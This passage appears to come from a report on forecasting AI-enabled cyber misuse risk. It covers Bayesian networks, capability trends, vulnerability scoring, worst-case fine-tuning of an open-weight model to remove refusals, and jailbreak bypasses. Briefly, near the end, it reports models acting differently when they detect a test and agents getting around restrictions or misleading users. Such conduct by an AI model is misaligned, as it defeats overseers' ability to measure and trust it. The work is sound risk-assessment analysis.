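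The workshop paper on open problems in risk modelling, also by Jackson and colleagues, compares the two approaches. The scenario method describes particular attacks in detail, while the network is meant to show how capabilities, attackers and defences jointly determine whether the risk crosses a threshold. SaferAI's scenarios are also Bayesian networks, but sparse ones in which each step depends only on the previous step and the benchmark score. They can give the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other.

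Richer networks need much more information. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Some of the available data are also biased, since security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address.

Jackson and colleagues propose testing a network against past events, for example by giving it only earlier data and checking whether it would have predicted two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, reported in November, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage operation. A network built around AI as an assistant to human hackers might have no node for an AI that does most of the work. Changing its probabilities would not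 fix that, so people who maintain such networks need to review the diagram as well as the numbers.

### Why a standard network can't include a feedback loop

A wave of attacks leads firms to improve their defences, and attackers then change their methods in response. A diagram of this would need an arrow from attacks to defences and another back to attacks. Standard Bayesian networks don't allow such loops, because the computer calculates each node from its causes. It would need the state of the defences to calculate the chance of an attack, but the state of the defences would itself depend on that chance.

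The usual solution is to give every quantity a separate node for each period. Attacks in January affect defences in February, which affect attacks in February, and so on. All the arrows then run forward in time or within a single month, and they form no loops. The result is a dynamic Bayesian network.

Suppose the chance of a wave of attacks in a given month is 50% when defences are weak and 10% when they are strong. Weak defences have a 60% chance of becoming strong by the next month if there is a wave, and a 10% chance if there isn't. The overall chance that weak defences become strong is therefore 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% a month. Suppose also that attackers have a 30% chance each month of finding a way around strong defences, which makes the defences weak again.

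| Assumption | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only defenders react | 50% | 36% | 27% | 10% |
| Both sides react | 50% | 36% | 31% | 28% |

The extension needs estimates of how quickly each side responds, but there is little evidence on this. Cosandal and colleagues' models of attackers and patches follow both sides over time, but they use illustrative numbers.

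### Turning an estimate into a forecast

Both approaches estimate damage for a given level of capability. To forecast damage at a later date, one can replace today's benchmark score with the probabilities of the scores that models may reach by then:

expected damage at time t = Σ P_t(b) × R_t(b)

Here b is a benchmark score, P_t(b) is the probability that the best available model has that score at time t, and R_t(b) is the expected yearly damage if it does. The sum runs over all possible scores. R also depends on t because the same capability may do more or less damage later, as attempts and defences change.

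Suppose the expected damage is $100 million a year at today's score, $200 million at a middle score and $500 million if models solve every task. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that the score will be unchanged in a year, a 50% chance of the middle score and a 30% chance of the highest score. The expected damage is then 20 + 100 + 150 = $270 million. If better defences halved the chance of success at every score, it would fall to $135 million, and if attempts also doubled, it would return to $270 million. In this example, doubling the attempts or halving their chance of success changes the expected damage almost as much as a year of progress in AI.

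Neither paper carries out this last step. SaferAI's network could already use a projection, since it can accept a range of benchmark scores instead of a single score. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports results for only two levels of capability, the best AI of October 2025 and an AI that solves every task, and gives no date for the second. The researchers warn against treating the results as a forecast. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't respond, although they explain how to add safeguards and defences.

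Jackson and colleagues describe how a network could take in new evidence, which corrects today's estimate, and explore "what-if" scenarios, which show what would follow if something happened. A scenario becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely it is and by when. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), projects the threat landscape to 2028.

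Damage can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with AI. SaferAI's researchers cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment rose from $1.5 million to $3.9 million in one year, and a later survey in which it fell from $2 million to $1 million. If R_t(b) can double or halve in a year anyway, a doubling caused by AI would be hard to detect.

### How well trends predicted AI's hacking ability

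Forecasters usually estimate P_t(b) by extending a trend. AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time provide one of the best tests of this method. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), by May Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

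If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. The table applies this to AISI's figures and to three other sources. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the British government told business leaders in April that AISI had found a doubling time of four months. The four-month figure could be a new estimate or a rounding of the old one. METR measured software engineering instead of hacking. Lyptus Research's hacking estimates, reported by The Decoder, are based on tasks that models complete half the time.

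| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| British government, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |

At AISI's November rate, tasks would have become 1.7 times as long by May, and at the February rate, 2.4 times as long. The two new models exceeded both figures. Both forecasts correctly predicted growth but underestimated its rate, which is more dangerous than overestimating it for a developer deciding how large a safety margin it needs.

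The growth implied by the two AISI rates differs by a factor of about two after one year and about four after two. A forecaster could have allowed for this by giving a range of doubling times, such as four to eight months, which would have meant growth of 2.8 to 8 times in one year and 8 to 64 times in two. AISI couldn't tell whether the new models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, so even that range might have been too narrow.

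Lyptus's two estimates show how much the rate of progress depends on where the trend starts. Using all the data since 2019 gives more measurements but includes an earlier, slower period. Recent data alone may better reflect current progress, but with fewer measurements, one unusually good model can change the rate a lot.

Lyptus's results also depend heavily on the token budget, as AISI's do. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of progress that Lyptus estimates, an increase of that size would take about ten months. AISI keeps the budget for its series at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time.

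AISI's time-horizon series may also stop being useful. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI's longest task would take a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost all of the longest tasks even under the token limit, and without it their success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Once models can solve all the tasks in a test, the measured trend flattens even if they keep improving. Similarly, the estimated damage in a SaferAI scenario would stop rising if models solved every task in Cybench and BountyBench.

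Models have more room to improve on AISI's simulated networks. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. These success rates are very uncertain because each comes from only 10 attempts. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

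KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC announced on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. The result is further evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't give a new doubling time, because solving one network for the first time is a single event measured on a different scale.

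### Errors about capability and errors about harm

A forecast can be wrong about how capable AI will become or about how much harm a given capability will cause. AISI's revisions corrected errors about capability. SaferAI's experts could only misjudge the harm, because each question specified what the AI could do.

In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the uncertainty about harm is much larger than the estimated effect of AI improvement. Moving from the best AI of October 2025 to one that solves every benchmark task raises the most likely damage by a factor of 1.9. At the October 2025 level, the 95th percentile of estimated damage is about 200 times the 5th. Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave most of that range. This comparison is limited because a language model produced the ranges, and a system well beyond these benchmarks could increase the damage by much more than a factor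 of 1.9.

Relative changes in risk may be easier to forecast than dollar amounts. If a forecaster assumes there are 12 ransomware gangs today when there are really 48, and the number would grow by the same proportion either way, the estimates for both levels of capability are a quarter of what they should be, but the ratio between them is unaffected. The forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the total and still be roughly right that the risk will double. The ratio can be wrong, however, if the error affects only the future estimate, such as misjudging how many new attackers a better model will attract or how quickly firms will improve their defences.

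AISI's data can't settle the question of harm either. The institute says its results don't show how models would perform against actively defended company networks. Records of real attacks could help, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that public databases of software flaws usually don't note whether AI was involved. If ransomware damage doubled next year, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to AI.

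Forecasters can at least publish their predictions about capability and harm separately. Suppose a forecaster predicts that over a year, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete will grow by a factor of 2.8 and successful attacks will rise by 40%. Attacks then rise by 40% as predicted, but task length grows by a factor of 5.9. Anyone who checked only the number of attacks would call the forecast a success, although it badly underestimated AI's progress and overestimated how much harm each gain in capability would cause. These two errors cancelled out, but they may not the following year.

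## Checking forecasts against outcomes: the example of software vulnerabilities

Security specialists rate software flaws with both a largely fixed score and a regularly updated forecast. Attackers target thousands of known flaws every month, so researchers can compare the forecast with many outcomes, which nobody can yet do for AI risk.

### A fixed score and a moving one

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly this would affect the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification from the non-profit that owns CVSS, defines the base metrics as qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. CVSS also has metrics that change with outside events, but the US National Vulnerability Database publishes only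 the base metrics, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. Most users therefore see a score that stays the same when someone publishes code for attacking the flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that sensors will observe an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which covered the twelve months after disclosure. Users found this impractical because they were deciding what to patch in the next cycle, so the developers switched to 30 days in 2022. The shorter period also lets the developers check each forecast a month later.

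Neither number measures risk on its own. FIRST's *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do.

### How EPSS produces a probability

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest public account of EPSS and describes its third version. For each flaw, the model uses 1,477 inputs, including the software's vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics, keywords in its description, mentions on Twitter and its presence in hacking tools. The group of inputs on published attack code has the most influence.

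The outcome data come from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

The developers train a series of decision trees on a year of this data, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every day they refresh the inputs and recalculate all the scores. The learned relationship between inputs and attacks stays fixed until they release a new version, so the forecasts can go out of date despite the daily updates. Empirical Security, the company that now produces the scores, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that the third version's accuracy fell slightly over two years.

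A new version of the forecasting model can also change a flaw's score when nothing about the flaw has changed. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, one flaw's score rose from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June 2026, the announced release date of the fifth version. Anyone comparing forecasts over time needs to know which version produced each one.

### Comparing EPSS with CVSS

The developers judge a patching strategy by three numbers. Effort is the share of all flaws that the strategy selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers then target. Effort matters because companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month.

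To test the third version, Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data up to October 2022, recorded its scores on 1 December and counted attacks over the next 30 days. The table also shows the fourth version's results from 2025.

| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| 2022: EPSS 8.8% or higher | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
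| 2022: CVSS 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| 2022: EPSS at the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| 2022: EPSS 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| 2025: CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| 2025: EPSS with roughly the same coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The efficiencies in the first two rows follow from other figures that Jacobs and colleagues report.

The fifth version of EPSS scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks attacked flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. The third version's 0.779 came from different data, so the fifth version's lower figure doesn't show a decline. The announcement also says that Anthropic recommends EPSS to security teams preparing for a surge of flaws in the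 age of AI.

These comparisons come from the developers of EPSS, and Empirical Security sells services based on it. The comparisons also use CVSS for a task that FIRST says CVSS isn't designed for. Coverage counts every attacked flaw equally, but Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations. Covering 82% of attacked flaws may therefore prevent much more or much less than 82% of the damage. Even so, an eightfold difference in effort is strong evidence that severity alone is a poor predictor of which flaws attackers will target next.

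### Do the scores rise too late?

The sensors miss some attacks because they mostly detect those for which someone has written a signature, and they monitor internet-facing systems more closely than medical devices or industrial machinery. If they detected attacks on only half of the flaws that attackers targeted, a flaw with an accurate 10% forecast of an observed attack would have a 20% chance of being attacked. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but think the data represent mass exploitation well.

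In *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, Parla (2024) argues that EPSS follows exploitation more than it predicts it. The study used a catalogue of known exploited flaws from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It included 57 recent flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9, and 42 of them had consistently low EPSS scores before they entered the catalogue. More than two thirds of the 250 flaws added during the study scored below the 36% threshold just before they were added.

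Some of this would happen even with a perfect forecast. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of attack, attackers will attack about 100 of them, and all 100 will have had low scores. Checking whether 1% was too low also requires counting the flaws that nobody attacked, but Parla's sample leaves those out.

Still, EPSS covered 68% of attacked flaws at the 36% threshold in the developers' test but less than a third of the additions to CISA's catalogue, probably because most flaws in the developers' test had been attacked before. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, but the sensors had recorded attacks on only 12,243 different flaws in 78 months, an average of 157 new ones a month. The test therefore mostly measured how well EPSS identifies flaws that attackers keep using. First attacks are harder to predict, and forecasting the first catastrophic misuse of an AI system would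 be a similar task.

The EPSS maintainers reply that the scores are for flaws with no evidence of exploitation, and that such evidence should override the score when it exists. They tried adding recent attacks as an input, but the model then gave low scores to almost everything without a recorded attack. The third version still uses some evidence of exploitation, because one of its inputs is whether a flaw appears in CISA's catalogue.

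Outsiders can't fully investigate these errors. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or code, although the developers have published their general methods and results. Jacobs and colleagues explain that companies contribute proprietary data so that the scores can be public. Parla could check past scores because anyone can download them, but couldn't establish why they were low.

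### NIST's proposal

Mell, formerly of the US standards institute NIST, and Spring of CISA proposed a complementary measure. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, use a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already observed its exploitation:

LEV ≥ 1 − ∏(1 − EPSSᵢ × wᵢ/30)

Here EPSSᵢ is the score at the start of period i, and wᵢ is the period's length in days, up to 30. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16%, but combining its scores over 20 periods gives 70%. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by this combined figure or its current EPSS score, whichever is higher, and counting flaws on a list of known exploited ones as 100%.

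The formula can give a result that is far too high if attackers keep targeting the same flaws. Suppose 100 flaws each score 5% every month, and attackers target the same five every month. Each month's forecast is right, but only 5% of the flaws are ever attacked, while the formula gives 46% after a year. Mell and Spring call their result a lower bound because EPSS underestimates the danger from flaws that attackers have already used. But the formula needs the chance of attack for flaws that haven't been attacked before, which in this example is zero after the first month.

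Mell and Spring acknowledge that linked errors could distort the result and that its margin of error is unknown. They have asked companies for data to test it. Linked errors could also distort the result when forecasters turn a monthly probability for an AI system into a yearly one.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who gives every flaw the average rate is well calibrated but can't tell anyone which flaws to fix.

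The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) × Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is a forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose attackers target 4 of 100 flaws, including 3 of the 5 that looked most dangerous.

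| Forecast | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4% for every flaw | Yes | 0.038 |
| 60% for the five, 1% for the rest | Yes | 0.022 |
| 90% for the five, 1% for the rest | No, too confident about the five | 0.026 |
| 0% for every flaw | No | 0.040 |

EPSS's third version had a Brier score of 0.0162, and its forecasts closely matched the observed frequencies. Jacobs and colleagues call the score "objectively very low", but any sensible forecast of a rare event gets a low score. Attackers targeted about 4% of flaws in the test, so forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.039. EPSS's score was 58% lower than that, which is better evidence of its skill than the low score alone.

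The table also shows a weakness of the Brier score for rare events. A forecast that ruled out attacks altogether scored 0.040, almost as good as a forecast of the correct average, 4%.

### Why catastrophes resist checking

A system-year is one AI system in use for one year. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate r per system-year, the probability of none in n system-years is exp(−rn). For 50 system-years, this probability is 0.61 at a 1% annual rate and 0.37 at 2%. If someone initially thought the two rates equally likely, 50 system-years without a catastrophe would raise their probability for the lower rate from 50% to only 62%.

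Telling the two rates apart with about a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 1,600 system-years of observation. The expected number of catastrophes in that time would be 16 at the lower rate and 32 at the higher, and no society would accept either number in order to check a forecast.

Real records contain even less information than this calculation assumes. Fifty products built on the same model may share a gap in their safeguards, so they don't count as 50 independent tests. Years without a catastrophe among weaker models also provide little evidence about a stronger one, particularly if attackers are saving their methods for it.

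### What developers could forecast and score

Developers can make checkable forecasts about events that contribute to catastrophic risk but happen more often than catastrophes. They would need to publish each forecast before the period it covers and have someone outside the company judge the outcome.

| Quantity | Example of a forecast | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first confirmed bypass | 90% chance within 30 days of release | An outside tester reproduces the bypass |
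| Repair time | 80% chance of a fix within 7 days of a report | The tester finds that the method and close variations no longer work |
| Detected misuse | 70% chance of 20 to 60 confirmed cases in a quarter | An auditor reviews the cases against published criteria |
| Capability at a later date | 50% chance that a model passes a stated test within a year | Testers use the same tasks and token budget |

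Forecasters can predict the time to a bypass by giving probabilities for several deadlines. Suppose one forecaster had given 60%, 90% and 98% for a bypass of Claude Fable 5 within 7, 30 and 90 days, and another had given 10%, 40% and 70%. Amazon reported a bypass within three days of release, so their average Brier scores would be about 0.06 and 0.42 (lower is better). The rules also have to cover withdrawals. Fable 5 was offline for most of its first month, so the lack of a reported universal jailbreak in that month was a weak test of any forecast.

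Repair forecasts must include vulnerabilities that are still open when the period ends. If a developer counts only completed repairs, it leaves its slowest cases out of the average, and its record looks better than it should.

The number of misuse cases a developer detects depends on how hard it looks. If there are 100 cases a quarter and monitoring improves from catching 20% to 40% of them, detected cases rise from 20 to 40 with no change in misuse. Developers could estimate the share they catch by having testers plant realistic cases. The estimate would be uncertain because real attackers may hide better than testers, but it would help distinguish better monitoring from more misuse.

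Capability forecasts, such as AISI's projections of hacking ability, are easier to settle, provided the test still has tasks that models can't do.

AI developers release far fewer models than there are software flaws, so judging the calibration of their forecasts will take time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 20 independent events and only 16 happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. Developers could build a record faster by using common definitions and pooling their results, although bypasses of related models may not be independent.

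### What a good record would say about catastrophe

A good forecasting record would support some of the inputs to a risk estimate, such as how often gaps appear and how long they stay open, but it would not show how often a gap leads to a catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict 24 serious bypasses a year. One thinks each bypass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1 in 100,000. They would get the same score for predicting bypasses, but the first expects 0.024 catastrophes a year and the second expects 0.00024.

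Common misuse may also be a poor guide to rare attackers who are skilled, patient and well funded. Forecasters could accurately predict the number of fraud cases for years and still learn little about who might try to make a biological weapon.

A poor forecasting record can be more informative than a good one. If a developer repeatedly expects bypasses to take months and they take days, any catastrophe estimate that relies on those expectations needs revision, even if no catastrophe has happened.

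## The case for one-off assessments, and when to repeat them

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophic misuse against outcomes, which is a good reason to prefer tests that other people can repeat today. Defenders of one-off assessments can also argue that the most important decision falls on a single day, that developers soon replace their models, and that a safety margin can cover what changes in between. The strength of these arguments depends a lot on the kind of model.

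### One decision, on one day

A developer has to decide by release day whether its model is safe enough, and a one-off assessment gives it the latest evidence. OpenAI accordingly publishes its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release. An estimate of the risk eighteen months after release may seem unnecessary if the developer has nothing left to decide by then.

With a closed model, however, the developer keeps making decisions after release. It can tighten its classifiers, restrict some users or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Assessment results from release day may be too old to inform these decisions.

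Release is the final decision about an open-weight model. The developer can't correct a mistake afterwards, so it needs more than a snapshot, even though a final decision seems to favour one. In the invented example of System B, whose risk doubled every three months, intervening after six months cut the first year's expected harmful events from 0.054 to 0.016. If System B were open-weight, nobody could intervene in this way, so the developer would have to consider the whole rise in risk before release.

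A defender of one-off assessments could reply that the developer can make the model as dangerous as possible and test the result, instead of predicting when attackers will improve it.

### Worst-case testing of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to cause as much harm as it could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

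Testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would have been misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, that version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI assumed that attackers understood machine learning, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs the trainer wants. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact.

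For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. It kept professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks for the final test.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

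The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Any gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

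### Which later changes the test could anticipate

The test covered changes that people were almost certain to make after the release, including removing the model's refusals, training it further and letting it try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. They note that that many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

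Other changes were harder to anticipate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might get better results from the model with larger datasets, specialised hacking software, scaffolds that divide work among several agents, or help from other models. Attackers could also train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI saw no improvement when it trained gpt-oss on successful examples from a precursor of o3, but this is weak evidence about what attackers could do with examples from the much stronger models of 2026. OpenAI's "worst case" was therefore limited to what it could produce with the methods it tried in 2025.

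Suppose a test did find a true ceiling, p_max, on the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the targets' defences don't weaken, the hazard rate at any later time t then satisfies

h(t) ≤ a(t) × p_max

With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and an acceptable rate of 0.05 harmful events a year, the model is acceptable if there are no more than 500 attempts a year. The assessor would have to argue that attempts won't exceed 500, which is much easier than predicting when each improvement will arrive. Cheaper computing power wouldn't raise the ceiling, which was already set with wealthy attackers in mind, but it would let more people reach it, so a(t) could still rise.

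This approach works well only if the worst case is acceptable. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for cyber capability, so a more aggressive capability test could only have confirmed that it was dangerous. The safety of releasing such a model depends on safeguards and access restrictions, which can fail later. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Worst-case testing would then give developers a reason to withhold those models, but wouldn't show how to release them safely.

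OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to existing open-weight models. On most of its biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss. The comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. The conclusion that gpt-oss adds little also becomes more likely to hold over time, because it adds less to what attackers can do as stronger open-weight models appear.

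If every developer reasoned this way, though, many small increases could add up to a large rise in total risk. Ten successive releases, each 10% more capable than the best existing open-weight model, would raise capability by a factor of 2.6. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

### Comparing models with a fixed test

A fixed test lets developers compare models, because under the same settings any difference in scores comes from the models or from chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using fixed sets of tasks to track known problems across model generations, such as agents getting around restrictions or misleading users. If a new model does worse than its predecessor, OpenAI can see that a problem has returned.

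A fixed test can also become less realistic as models improve. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The model may then adjust its behaviour to the test's apparent purpose, so its score could change even though its behaviour in real use has not.

OpenAI studied this with models that often reason about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company, since one would expect models to behave better when they detect a test. The tests therefore gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but they still helped to rank the models, because those that scored better tended to behave better in real use.

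A ranking is enough to choose between two models or notice that a new one is worse, but not to decide whether either is safe. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations from real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. When developers replace an outdated test, they can run the old and new versions on the same few models so they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in risk.

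### How long a model stays in use

Frequent releases also strengthen the case for one-off assessments, because a model has less time to become dangerous if its developer soon replaces it. By early December 2026, OpenAI had published system cards for GPT-6.2, three months after it released GPT-6 Astra. If System B's developer withdrew it after three months, the expected number of harmful events would be 0.0036, compared with 0.054 over a full year.

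But a replacement helps only if it resets the risk. Suppose the developer releases a new model every three months and withdraws the old one. If each new model starts at System B's original rate of 1% a year and then follows the same curve, the year's total risk is 4 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.014. If each one starts at the rate its predecessor had reached, the total is 0.054, the same as if the developer had never replaced the model. The second case could happen if attackers' methods still work on the new version and the number of attackers keeps growing.

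Developers may also keep selling an old model alongside the new one, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. A one-off assessment of the newest model doesn't cover the older ones that people still use.

### Choosing a safety margin

Between two assessments, a safety margin has to cover whatever growth the developer won't see. If the measured quantity doubles every T months and tests are Δ months apart, the margin must be at least

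M = 2^(Δ/T)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. With tests six months apart, the margin must cover growth of 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times. A developer that considered it unacceptable for a model to complete tasks that take a person 24 hours would have to act when a test showed that the model could complete 10-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Margin for tests every 3 months | Margin for tests every 6 months | Margin for tests every 12 months |
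|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

These margins are large enough only if the developer can act as soon as it has a result. If it needs another month to respond, the margin for six-monthly tests rises from 2.4 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8. If the test might also understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the margin has to be about 4.2.

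Large margins force developers to restrict models that are still well below the danger level. If the limit is 24 hours, a developer that tests annually would have to act at about 4 hours, while one that tests every three months could wait until about 15 hours. More frequent testing costs more but lets people use capable models for longer.

The margin of 2.4 applies to successive models. AISI's trend describes the best models available at each date, so it suits a developer that tests its newest model every six months, or a government that follows the whole frontier. Updated versions released under one name also count as successive models here.

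A single model with fixed parameters won't double its abilities every 4.7 months. Its margin has to cover what outsiders can add, which can exceed the gain from six months of progress between models. In AISI's tests, for example, the larger token budget let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long. An assessor who had used only the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold margin on release day. Testing with the larger budget would have removed that error and left the margin to cover later improvements.

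Assessors also need to express the margin in the right units, since a model that can complete tasks 2.4 times as long may cause more or less than 2.4 times as much harm.

One could object that choosing a margin requires a forecast, because the margin depends on a future growth rate. A defender of snapshots can reply that an upper limit on growth is easier to estimate than the full path of the risk, but that estimate can still be wrong. In November 2025, a developer using AISI's doubling time of eight months would have chosen a margin of 1.7 for six-monthly tests. At the faster rate that AISI estimated in February, that margin would have lasted only three and a half months. The developer should therefore publish the growth rate it assumed, so others can tell when the margin is no longer large enough.

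A margin for steady growth also does little against sudden failures, such as a universal jailbreak.

### How easily a forecast can be adjusted

A developer with a favourable forecast has an advantage over one with an unfavourable test result, because nobody can show for some time that the forecast is wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that small changes in poorly supported assumptions can greatly change a risk estimate. They also note that frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to play down their systems' risks.

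Suppose an estimate is the product of five uncertain factors. Lowering each by 20% cuts the result by 67%, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If experts disagree about each factor by much more than 20%, outsiders may find it hard to object to any one of the lower values.

Adding time to a model gives the forecaster even more choices to make. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters can be linked in 10 pairs and ten parameters in 45. A model that follows five quantities over two periods has ten parameters, so it has more than four times as many possible links as a model of those quantities at a single date. Jackson and colleagues say one alternative is to keep the models simple and update them often, but people at the workshop doubted there were enough resources to keep up with the updates.

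Developers can adjust snapshots too. A developer can choose an easy test, give the model a small token budget or stop red teaming before anyone finds a serious gap. It can also decide after seeing the results that a higher level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice tries to prevent this by having developers define their risk tiers in advance. Developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

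The same remedy would work for forecasts. Before entering any test results, a developer could publish its method and the level of risk at which it would restrict the model. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds set in advance will need simpler and more repeatable modelling than exploratory research does. The danger that forecasters will adjust their forecasts is therefore a good reason to limit what they can change and to have outsiders check their work. It is a weaker reason to have no forecast, because a developer that releases a model based on a one-off assessment is still assuming something about the months ahead.

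### Repeating an assessment by date or after an event

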